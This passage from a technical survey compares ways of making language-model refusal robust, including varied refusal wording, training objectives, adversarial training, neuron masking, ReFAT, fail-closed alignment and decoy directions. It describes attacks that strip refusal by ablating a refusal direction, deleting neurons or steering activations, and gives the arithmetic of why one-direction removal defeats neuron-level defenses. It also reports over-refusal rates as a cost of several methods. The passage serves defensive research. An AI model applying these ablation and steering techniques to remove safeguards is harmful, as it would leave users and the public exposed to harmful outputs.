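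In a closer test on the final model, Labunets took the activation on each harmful prompt and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts. The average of these differences, called refusal residuals, is the refusal direction. Labunets then applied one tiny training step on the first token of a reply and recorded how the activation moved. At layer 7, training toward a refusal moved it along the refusal direction, while training toward a harmful answer or a random English word moved it the opposite way. The residuals and the movements caused by refusal targets both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, although the 60 vectors in each set could have spread over many more directions.

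The main axis of the movements only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. At layer 7, the overlap between the remaining directions depended more on which dataset the prompts came from than on whether the target was a refusal. The steps also started from a finished model, so they show the effect of further refusal training, which may differ from the effect of the original training.

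### Fine-tuning with 1 to 16 openings

The best evidence that the openings of refusals matter comes from an experiment in which Labunets varied them and kept the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo 2 to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers. Depending on the copy, the training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each about equally common. Because a model that refuses more can lose more refusals, Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions.

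With more openings, the refusal residuals had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction eliminated fewer refusals. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of only seven refusals on 40 questions (22 against 15). After its largest drop, each copy became less vulnerable as training continued, so varied openings aren't the only thing that affects how many refusals the removal eliminates.

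The starting model had also been safety-trained. It had a refusal direction before it saw the chemistry questions, and the new training could have reused that direction. Training a base model to refuse, with varied openings from the start, would test the explanation more directly.

A higher stable rank means that refusal is spread over more directions, but those directions may not be redundant. The smaller loss of refusals after removing one direction suggests some redundancy, but Labunets didn't remove several at once. Wollschläger and colleagues found that each additional direction they removed from Gemma 2 2B weakened refusal further, so varied openings might just increase the number of directions an attacker has to remove. On the other hand, Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test its removal, which favors the attacker. Labunets tested one model family, at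 one billion parameters, with small sets of English prompts, and considers varied refusals alone unlikely to be a complete defense.

### Larger models

The closest test on larger models changed much more than the opening of each refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with long refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary examples. Each refusal began with a neutral overview of the topic, so the first words varied with the subject. It then declined and gave ethical reasons. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

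| Model | Original refusals | Long refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

These differences are far larger than the one in OLMo 2, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from varied openings. The long refusals also differed in length and structure, and the researchers compared them with the original models, not with models trained equally on short refusals. Their judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so a bland overview that never declined could have counted as a refusal.

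Removing the refusal direction also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original's fell from 47.5 to 46.8. This suggests that the new refusals shared more of the network with the model's other abilities. An attacker would then be left with a less capable model, which is a deterrent but doesn't make refusal impossible to remove.

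Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, isolated the effect of wording better, but tested over-refusal instead of ablation. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only how the refusals were written. The table shows the share of requests the model answered in two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous and two sets of harmful ones.

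| Refusals used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A standard refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% and 46% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% and 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |

Varied phrases reduced over-refusal without making the model answer harmful requests more often. A fixed polite greeting (second row) did nearly as much harm as a fixed refusal, so repetition itself seems to be a large part of the problem.

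Kim and Kim found a likely reason by adding the refusal phrase only to training requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo. Models trained with other words answered at least 88% of them. A model can easily tie a fixed phrase to a single word in the request, so it learns refusal as an exception with a crude trigger and a repetitive response. Kim and Kim didn't remove the refusal direction from any of these models, so it is not yet known whether the 15 phrases would also have made refusal harder to ablate at this size.

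## Supervised, reasoning-based and preference training compared

The training objective may shape refusal as much as the wording of the examples does. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each. None of the nine resulting models had all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behavior that developers can correct with small edits. They call this a trilemma.

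### The three methods

In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate answers to 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. In reasoning-based fine-tuning, the examples also included reasoning by GPT-4o before each answer. After this training, Gemma wrote whether a request was harmful or safe before responding, even when asked where to buy a can of Coke. These written verdicts can be wrong. Llama once reasoned that a request for misleading social media posts was safe, then wrote the posts.

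ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) is a form of preference training. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and minimizes

L = −log P(preferred) − β log σ(log(O(preferred) / O(rejected)))

where P is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean), O = P/(1 − P) is the odds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term rewards imitation, as in supervised fine-tuning. The second adds a penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and −log σ is 0.22. If both answers are equally likely, it is 0.69. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.1.

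The methods used the same base models and training settings, but not the same data. Because ORPO needs pairs of answers, it was trained on 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, apparently all from BeaverTails. If so, the ORPO models were trained on almost three times as many safety prompts as the others and none of the 16,000 ordinary requests. Differences between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come partly from the data, so the comparison between supervised and reasoning-based training is more reliable.

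### Attack success and over-refusal

The researchers measured attack success on two sets of harmful prompts, 420 from StrongREJECT and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, most of which disguise the request. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from the XSTest benchmark.

| Model and training | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
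| Llama, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, supervised | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
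| Qwen, reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the most over-refusal in every model and also the highest attack success on StrongREJECT among the trained versions, so its extra refusals evidently didn't add safety. ORPO had the lowest attack success everywhere. Reasoning-based training had the lowest over-refusal in Gemma and Qwen, but on WildJailbreak it barely improved on supervised training in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

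Over-refusal could be higher than the table shows, especially for the reasoning models, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for standard phrases. A similar method found only 36% of the refusals when Yang and colleagues checked it against human labels on 50 responses from their reasoning model. Small differences also mean little, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran the ORPO version of Gemma twice under the same conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance.

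### Where refusal sits

To locate refusal, the researchers used activation patching, the same kind of swap that Frank used to find gate heads. After replacing one component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, they calculated

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. Suppose L is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers L to 1, the effect is 0.5, or half the difference between the two prompts. A negative effect means that patching made refusal stronger, so the component had been holding refusal back.

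The strongest effects were in late layers in all nine models. Within those layers, the pattern depended on both the model and the training.

| Model | Supervised | Reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head holds refusal back (−0.33) | One MLP layer promotes refusal (+0.90) | Several MLP layers share the effect |
| Gemma | All tested components promote refusal (+0.24 to +0.47) | One MLP layer holds refusal back (−0.44), another promotes it (+0.25) | Same even pattern as supervised |
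| Qwen | Late MLP layers promote refusal | One MLP layer holds refusal back (−0.36) | Late MLP layers promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO were also more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-based training. Patching may miss part of the effect of reasoning-based training because it measures a preference between opening tokens, while models trained this way often write out their reasoning before answering. Yang and colleagues found that written reasoning can account for part of a refusal by itself.

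Nguyen and colleagues describe Gemma's even circuits as redundant, but their patching results don't fit that description well. In a redundant circuit, patching one component should have almost no effect, yet each of the ten they tested (five MLP layers and five heads) had an effect of at least 0.24. Those effects add up to at least 2.4, although patching everything at once would give exactly 1. The components are more likely to be jointly necessary, or to act in sequence, so that patching one also changes the ones after it.

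The researchers attribute Gemma's over-refusal to the same evenness, since the circuit has no weak components. This could happen if every component pushes toward refusal and nothing offsets them when a harmless request sounds dangerous. The reasoning version of Gemma, which has an MLP layer that strongly opposes refusal, refused only two of the 250 harmless prompts.

But the other models don't support this explanation. Supervised Llama and Qwen refused about 60% of harmless prompts, though neither had an even circuit, and Llama's most influential head suppressed refusal. The training data may explain more. Reasoning examples include the reason a harmless request is acceptable. Without it, the model can learn to refuse based on a crude trigger. Kim and Kim found less over-refusal when they trained on reasons without a fixed refusal phrase.

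An even circuit doesn't guarantee resistance to attack either. Supervised Gemma complied with 31.0% of the StrongREJECT prompts and ORPO Gemma with none, though both have the same pattern. According to the paper, supervised Llama and Gemma are vulnerable to role-play and similar disguises because they rely on attention heads, but supervised Gemma doesn't rely on heads more than on MLP layers. Qwen was weaker against encoded text, but so was its base model, so that weakness probably didn't come from the safety training.

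### Steering toward refusal and away from it

Most of the steering experiments pushed the models toward refusal, so they test whether a developer could correct a model that is too permissive, not whether the model would withstand an attacker. The researchers steered either the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most ("recognition layers") or the layers where patching had the largest effect ("execution layers"). The table shows how the results changed from no steering to the greatest strength tested.

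| Model, training and layers | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, supervised, recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning, recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, supervised, recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, supervised, execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
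| Qwen, reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO, execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering worked best on the reasoning version of Gemma and the supervised version of Qwen, though steering Qwen's recognition layers halved the model's accuracy. The measurements are noisy. The ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% on MMLU in one unsteered run and 57.0% in another, although adding a vector of strength zero should change nothing.

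In Llama, the same steering at half the maximum strength cut MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 0% after supervised training, from 31.5% to 4.0% after reasoning-based training and from 28.5% to 0% after ORPO. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steered models must have stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety and general ability overlap in Llama but are separate in Gemma. The same steering strength may instead disturb Llama much more. They note that activations differ in scale between models, so a fairer test would compare steering that changes refusal by the same amount in each.

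Only two of the layer experiments pushed away from refusal, and their purpose was to reduce over-refusal.

| Model and training | Over-refusal | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ORPO | 31.6% → 20.4% | 3.2% → 4.0% | 45.0% → 45.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | 63.6% → 44.0% | 31.2% → 39.6% | 55.5% → 57.5% |

The Gemma result is the study's strongest evidence that a mechanism resists steering, but it is still weak. The steering was too weak to remove even half of the over-refusal, and harmful requests probably trigger refusal much more strongly than harmless ones do. An attacker could steer more strongly or remove the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. In Qwen, steering reduced over-refusal but also led to more harmful answers, much like the trade-off Joad and colleagues found when they steered with different refusal directions.

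Steering single attention heads didn't help. In the ORPO version of Gemma, it slightly increased over-refusal. When steered at its most influential head, the supervised version of Llama repeated the word "I" over and over, which a search for refusal phrases could count as a refusal.

### A law or a pattern in nine models

If refusal is distributed across the network, so that no small part carries much of the effect, editing a small part can't change the behavior much. But many components can write to one direction, so editing that direction may still change it. In the ORPO version of Gemma, steering along the refusal direction reduced over-refusal by about a third, while steering one head didn't reduce it.

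It's less clear why either property should conflict with keeping general ability. Nguyen and colleagues define separability as the ability to steer toward safety without losing capability, and all three versions of Gemma met that standard. They still count ORPO as failing it because of over-refusal, which is a different problem. Their main objection to reasoning-based training is the resources needed to generate the reasoning, which aren't part of the trilemma.

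The trilemma is therefore a pattern in nine models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, each trained once. The study left out reinforcement learning and did not combine reasoning with preference training, the obvious candidate for breaking the pattern. The amount of training may matter too. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives for further fine-tuning and found similar robustness with small amounts of training but large differences with larger amounts.

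A more targeted method already seems to avoid part of the conflict. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, trained chat models so that recognizing harm and refusing would occur together. For each harmful prompt, they measured how closely the activations matched a harmfulness direction (p_harm) and a refusal direction (p_ref), both as cosine similarities, and added the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

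where m is the minimum match they wanted. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, they penalized any positive match. They applied similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so that a model could still refuse if it recognized the harm late. A further term kept answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

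Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models over-refused less than the original chat models and were about as helpful overall. These results are good evidence against a general conflict between safety and ability, even in Llama. They don't show that a model can have all three properties, because the method ties refusal more tightly to two directions in a few layers. The two directions also became more alike, so removing one might now weaken both. Chua and colleagues tested attacks through prompts, not changes to the model's internals.

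### Models that recover from steering

Some models correct themselves after steering pushes them off topic, without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models for simple explanations while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on.

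Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling the 70B model to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

The researchers found 26 internal features that contribute to the restarts. Holding them at zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features didn't lower it. But a model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart, and reading what it has written seems to be enough. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic response, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering.

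This may not help much with refusal, because a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic and a check for relevance wouldn't catch it. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering toward harmful content. The nearest evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that an uncorrupted chain of thought helps maintain refusal under steering.

Detecting steering doesn't make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of cases with no false alarms. Yet under steering, it complied with harmful requests more often than the original model did at every strength tested, by 32 to 36 percentage points. This was partly because the training itself had weakened refusal. Before any steering, the trained model complied with 23% of harmful requests,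 compared with 1% for the original.

Further training sometimes restores refusal after steering. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), a permanent steering edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning partly reversed the drop, while reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly left it in place.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. The evidence so far mostly suggests that this concentrates refusal in fewer directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with two further-trained versions, one trained with disturbances to its input vectors and the other with disturbances to its internal activations. They measured how much of the variation between harmful and harmless activations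 lay along the main direction, and how often each model still refused harmful requests after they removed its refusal direction.

| Training | Share along the main direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed inputs | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 16.9% |

If these shares come from squared singular values, as is usual, they correspond to stable ranks of about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9. The model with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals, which agrees with Labunets's results in OLMo 2. Three models are too few to establish the connection, and the gap between 20.4% and 16.9% could be chance.

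In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained base Mistral-7B with R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of attack prompts, updates them as the model changes, and trains the model to refuse them. They tested each checkpoint against a fixed set of attacks and, at three of them, also against new attacks optimized for that checkpoint.

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers to ordinary requests |
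|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

The early scores were perfect because the model refused everything. As it became useful again, it also became vulnerable to attacks. At step 500, a copy trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning refused only 7.6% of the harmless prompts, and fixed attacks succeeded 57.8% of the time.

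Adversarial training moved refusal to an earlier layer but didn't spread it across more directions. The researchers searched each checkpoint for the direction that best controlled refusal with little effect on harmless prompts. They found it in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but in layer 0, the first layer, by step 250. Effective rank, another measure of how many directions a set of vectors occupies, stayed near 1.24 throughout. The amount of rotation didn't explain robustness either, since the directions rotated further in the supervised copy (53° against 43°), which was easier to attack.

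Removing the direction from the later checkpoints had the opposite effect from what Arditi and colleagues found. At step 500, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3%. Removing three directions at the same layer cut that rate to zero, but the model then refused 96.8% of the harmless prompts, and clearly helpful answers fell from 25% to 3.3%.

Toy design B behaves this way when someone deletes its permission signal, so the direction in layer 0 may carry information that the model needs before it will answer. Alternatively, removing the direction may have garbled the input, and adversarial training may have taught the model to refuse garbled input. Adding the direction on harmful prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because a permission signal should make the model answer those prompts.

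## Training refusal to survive the removal of neurons or directions

The adversarial training that Lan and colleagues used exposes a model to hostile prompts. Some newer methods instead damage the refusal mechanism itself during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, switched off the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusal and retrained the rest of the network to refuse anyway, a method they call distributed safety alignment. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made refusal very hard to remove by deleting neurons, but deleting one direction still removed it almost as easily as before.

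### Scoring the neurons that support refusal

Xie and colleagues paired harmful requests with example refusals and computed the loss L, the negative log probability that the model gives to the refusal. A neuron supports refusal if switching it off would raise L. Switching off every neuron in turn would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so they estimated the effect from the gradient. Switching off a neuron with activation a changes that activation by −a, so the loss changes by roughly −a × g, where g is the slope of L with respect to a. The score is

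S = average of max(0, −a × g)

over all prompts and token positions. A neuron with activation 2 and slope −0.3 scores 0.6, because the loss would rise by about 0.6 without it. If the slope is +0.3, the neuron works against refusal and scores zero. A score based on size alone would rank the two neurons equally. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the signed score led to better protection than choosing neurons by activation, gradient, magnitude or chance.

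The estimate scores each neuron separately, so it can't find backups. A neuron that stays silent until others fail has an activation of 0 and therefore a score of 0, even if it could contribute a lot later. Prakash and colleagues found many such silent features in Llama and Gemma. The score identifies only the neurons that carry refusal now, so the retraining has to handle whatever could replace them.

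### Masking, dropout and mixed data

The 8,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.5% of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, stay off throughout the retraining. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeNeuron, that instead freezes the safety neurons and trains the others. The frozen neurons still work, so the model already refuses and the gradient is small, as it is for the later tokens of a refusal. Switching the neurons off makes the model fail to refuse, which makes the gradient larger.

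A neuron held at zero gets almost no training. When the masks are removed at the end, the old refusal neurons should therefore return nearly unchanged, alongside whatever the other neurons have learned.

Masking alone could just move refusal to another small group of neurons. To discourage this, Xie and colleagues randomly drop 15% of the remaining neurons, with a new random choice at every token, and scale up the rest to keep the average signal the same. Suppose that refusal needs a signal of strength 3. If one neuron supplies all of it, dropout deletes the whole signal 15% of the time. If ten neurons supply 0.3 each, half or more of the signal disappears only about 1% of the time. More generally, if neuron j contributes c_j and the dropout rate is p, the variance of the signal is

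p/(1 − p) × Σ c_j²

With p = 0.15, this is 1.59 for the single neuron and 0.16 for the ten. The refusal loss grows at an increasing rate as the signal weakens, so a signal that varies more has a higher average loss, and training favors many small contributions over a few large ones. An attacker who deletes K neurons can lower the signal by at most √(K × Σ c_j²), which depends on the same sum of squares. Xie and colleagues derive both results from a simplified model in which contributions add up, and they don't present either as a guarantee for the whole network.

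The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The training loss is the loss on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals plus half the loss on these ordinary requests, and both sets of requests go through the damaged network.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

The strongest neuron attack in the study re-ranks each model's safety neurons in two ways and removes about 3,700 of them. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered with no attack, after this attack, and after removal of the refusal direction. A classifier judged the answers, and human experts reviewed them. "RLHF-Safety" is ordinary safety training with human preference data.

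| Training | No attack | Strongest neuron removal | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 279 | 299 |
| RLHF-Safety | 0 | 245 | 295 |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 | 295 |
| Distributed safety alignment | 0 | 9 | 289 |

Most of the drop from 279 to 9 didn't require masking or dropout. Xie and colleagues also tried plain retraining, with neither masking nor dropout, and variants with only one of them. After the same attack, these models answered 21 to 38 requests, so they achieved 89% to 96% of the full reduction.

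Plain retraining therefore did far better than SafeNeuron. The two methods used different training recipes, and Xie and colleagues ran the baselines with their published settings without further tuning. The difference in recipes probably explains much of the apparent advantage over SafeNeuron, more than the choice to switch neurons off instead of freezing them.

The choice of 8,000 neurons also needs some care. The results below are for different numbers of masked neurons. The second attack removes neurons according to a general pruning score that the training didn't use, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

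| Neurons masked | Harmful answers, strongest removal | Harmful answers, second attack | Harmless requests answered | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 168 | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 13 | 92.5% | 55.2% |
| 8,000 | 9 | 4 | 100% | 62.6% |
| 15,000 | 9 | 31 | 100% | 55.8% |
| 20,000 | 25 | 18 | 100% | 55.8% |

With 1,000 masked neurons, the model had a perfect score against the strongest removal because it refused most requests, much like the early checkpoints in Lan and colleagues' study. Harmless data in the training mix evidently doesn't always prevent this. The ARC results are also odd, because the chosen setting of 8,000 scores more than six points above every smaller and larger setting, and three points above the original model. Masking wouldn't explain such a peak, so chance variation between training runs may be large. The researchers also chose 8,000 partly by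 using the same attacks they report. The difference between 9 and 21 harmful answers is only 12 requests, and I expect some of it would disappear in a repeat with new prompts and several runs.

The evidence that refusal occupies more neurons is stronger. Xie and colleagues repeatedly found and removed whichever neurons currently mattered most, until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the retrained one. In a related test, the retrained model gave 38 harmful answers after losing 7,401 neurons and 39 after losing 10,191. An attacker who can only delete neurons therefore makes slow progress, even by adapting.

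Retraining barely increased over-refusal. On XSTest, the retrained model refused 4.8% of harmless requests, up from 4.0%, compared with 7.6% for SafeNeuron. After the strongest neuron removal, the retrained model still answered every harmless request in a separate check, and its ARC accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain why it gave few harmful answers.

Results on other language models were similar. After retraining, the strongest removal produced 3 harmful answers instead of 273 in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and 11 instead of 62 in Gemma 7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also takes images, retraining cut harmful answers after the removal from 228 to 20 when the image contained a harmful written instruction, but only from 243 to 231 when the image itself showed unsafe content.

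Two related methods also train models to refuse without their usual safety neurons. *Mask2Shield* disables selected safety neurons while the model learns to refuse. Across ten model configurations, removing neurons led to 80 to 279 harmful answers out of 313 before this training and 1 to 44 after it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) removes the safety neurons gradually during fine-tuning, starting with the most important. It reports that removing the original set this way was enough to make pruning attacks ineffective, without further rounds to find neurons that had taken over their role.

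### Many neurons can share one direction

Simple arithmetic explains how a model can withstand the loss of thousands of neurons and still fail when it loses one direction. Let v be a refusal direction of length 1, and suppose that neuron j adds c_j × v to the residual stream. The refusal signal is the sum of the c_j. Deleting some neurons subtracts only their own contributions. Ablating the direction replaces the state h with h′ = h − (v·h)v, and the signal that remains is

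v·h′ = v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0

because v·v = 1. The number of neurons doesn't appear in the result. For a total signal of 3, the possibilities look like this:

| Neurons writing along v | Signal after deleting three contributing neurons | Signal after removing v |
|---|---|---|
| 3, each adding 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, each adding 0.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1,000, each adding 0.003 | 2.991 | 0 |

If the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1, spreading the signal over ten neurons protects refusal from the first attack but not from the second.

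Dropout doesn't discourage neurons from writing in the same direction, because it penalizes the size of each neuron's contribution, not its direction. Ten neurons that each add 0.3 have the same sum of squares whether they write in one direction or ten. This would explain why removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B still produced 289 harmful answers (92%). Xie and colleagues didn't measure whether the new refusal neurons share a direction, so this explanation is untested.

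Using several directions isn't always enough either. Suppose five neurons write along v and five along a perpendicular direction u, producing a signal of 1.5 along each. Removing v leaves 1.5 along u. A model that refuses when either signal exceeds 1 would still refuse, but one that needs a combined signal above 2 would not. A defense has to create new directions and make later layers respond to each separately.

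In Llama-3.2-3B, distributed safety alignment did help against removal of the refusal direction, reducing harmful answers from 133 to 17. However, the original model was already much less vulnerable than Qwen, and ordinary safety training alone reduced harmful answers to 55. Perhaps Llama had other routes to refusal that retraining could strengthen, or the attack may have used a poor estimate of Llama's refusal direction. Repeating the removal with a newly computed direction would help distinguish between these explanations.

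### Training with the direction removed

One remedy is to remove the direction, rather than the neurons, during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues did this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). They had found that four kinds of hostile prompt shifted activations away from refusal along roughly the same direction. When they restored the usual signal along that direction, the prompts mostly stopped working.

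ReFAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests, with the refusal direction removed from its activations in some training passes. It recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The model therefore can't keep refusing in training for long by moving refusal to one new direction, because the next computation would find it. The training also includes ordinary requests with nothing removed. The table shows how often removing the direction led to harmful answers.

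| Model | Original | Plain refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Here the disturbance itself clearly matters, because plain training on the same refusals hardly helped Llama. In Xie and colleagues' study, by contrast, plain training provided most of the protection against neuron removal. This difference would follow from the arithmetic if plain training recruits more neurons but they still write along the old direction.

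ReFAT is an attempt to spread refusal across the model by training it to recognize harm from whatever remains once the refusal direction is removed. With the direction removed, the original Llama opened in a friendly tone and then helped, while the retrained model often opened in a similar tone but then refused. Its refusals therefore depended less on the first few words of the reply. It still failed on some adversarial prompts that led it to reply in another language or in slang, perhaps because the requests used to compute the direction were mostly in standard English.

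Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal. Llama answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest requests after the training, compared with 97.2% before, although the training data included 150 other XSTest examples. They tested only one removal of the direction and did not test an attacker who responds to the defense by removing more.

Coalson and Hong (2026) went further in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controls refusal, then trained the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed. They compared this with a variant that removes only the newest direction in each round. In Llama 3 8B, both versions produced several directions that could cause refusal when added. But with all ten removed, the rate of harmful answers was 97% for the variant and 1% for the full method.

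This comparison shows whether a model's several refusal directions are redundant, which adding directions can't reveal. It may also point to a weakness in ReFAT, which removes only the current direction, so a model can return to an earlier one. However, the 1% figure covers only the ten directions that the model had just learned to do without. It shows that the training achieved its aim, but an attacker would look for an eleventh direction. Five of the ten were also nearly inactive on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear forms of refusal that no single direction captures.

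The increase in over-refusal varied widely across models. On 50 XSTest requests, the share that Llama 3 8B answered fell from 98% to 92%, while the share that Llama 2 7B answered fell from 72% to 46%.

The name "fail-closed" comes from safety systems that deny access when something breaks. Toy design B, which declines unless it receives a permission signal, would be fail-closed in this strict sense. Coalson and Hong's models are closer to design A with several danger detectors. If one detector is removed, the others still work, but if all of them miss a dangerous request, nothing in the training would make the model decline.

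### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried to spread refusal out by training models on long refusals, and these models mostly kept refusing after the refusal direction was removed. They made the test fairer by computing new directions on each retrained model and using the one that weakened refusal most while leaving the text coherent. They didn't remove several directions together, repeat the removal, or measure over-refusal.

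Their evidence that the signal spread out is weaker than their evidence that refusal survived. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the network, and found that removing a direction shrank this distance less in the retrained models. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 112.0 to 83.3 in the original and from 74.6 to 61.0 in the retrained version. But after the removal, the original model refused far fewer harmful requests than the retrained one despite its larger remaining distance, so the distance evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses. Counting how many directions an attacker must remove would test more directly whether the signal spread out.

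### Hiding the direction behind decoys

An attack of this kind depends on finding the right direction, so a defender can also try to mislead the attacker. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, edited a few little-used MLP neurons so that they respond to the refusal signal by writing a large decoy vector at right angles to it. The edit leaves the refusal mechanism in place, but an attacker who computes a difference-in-means direction mostly finds and removes the decoy.

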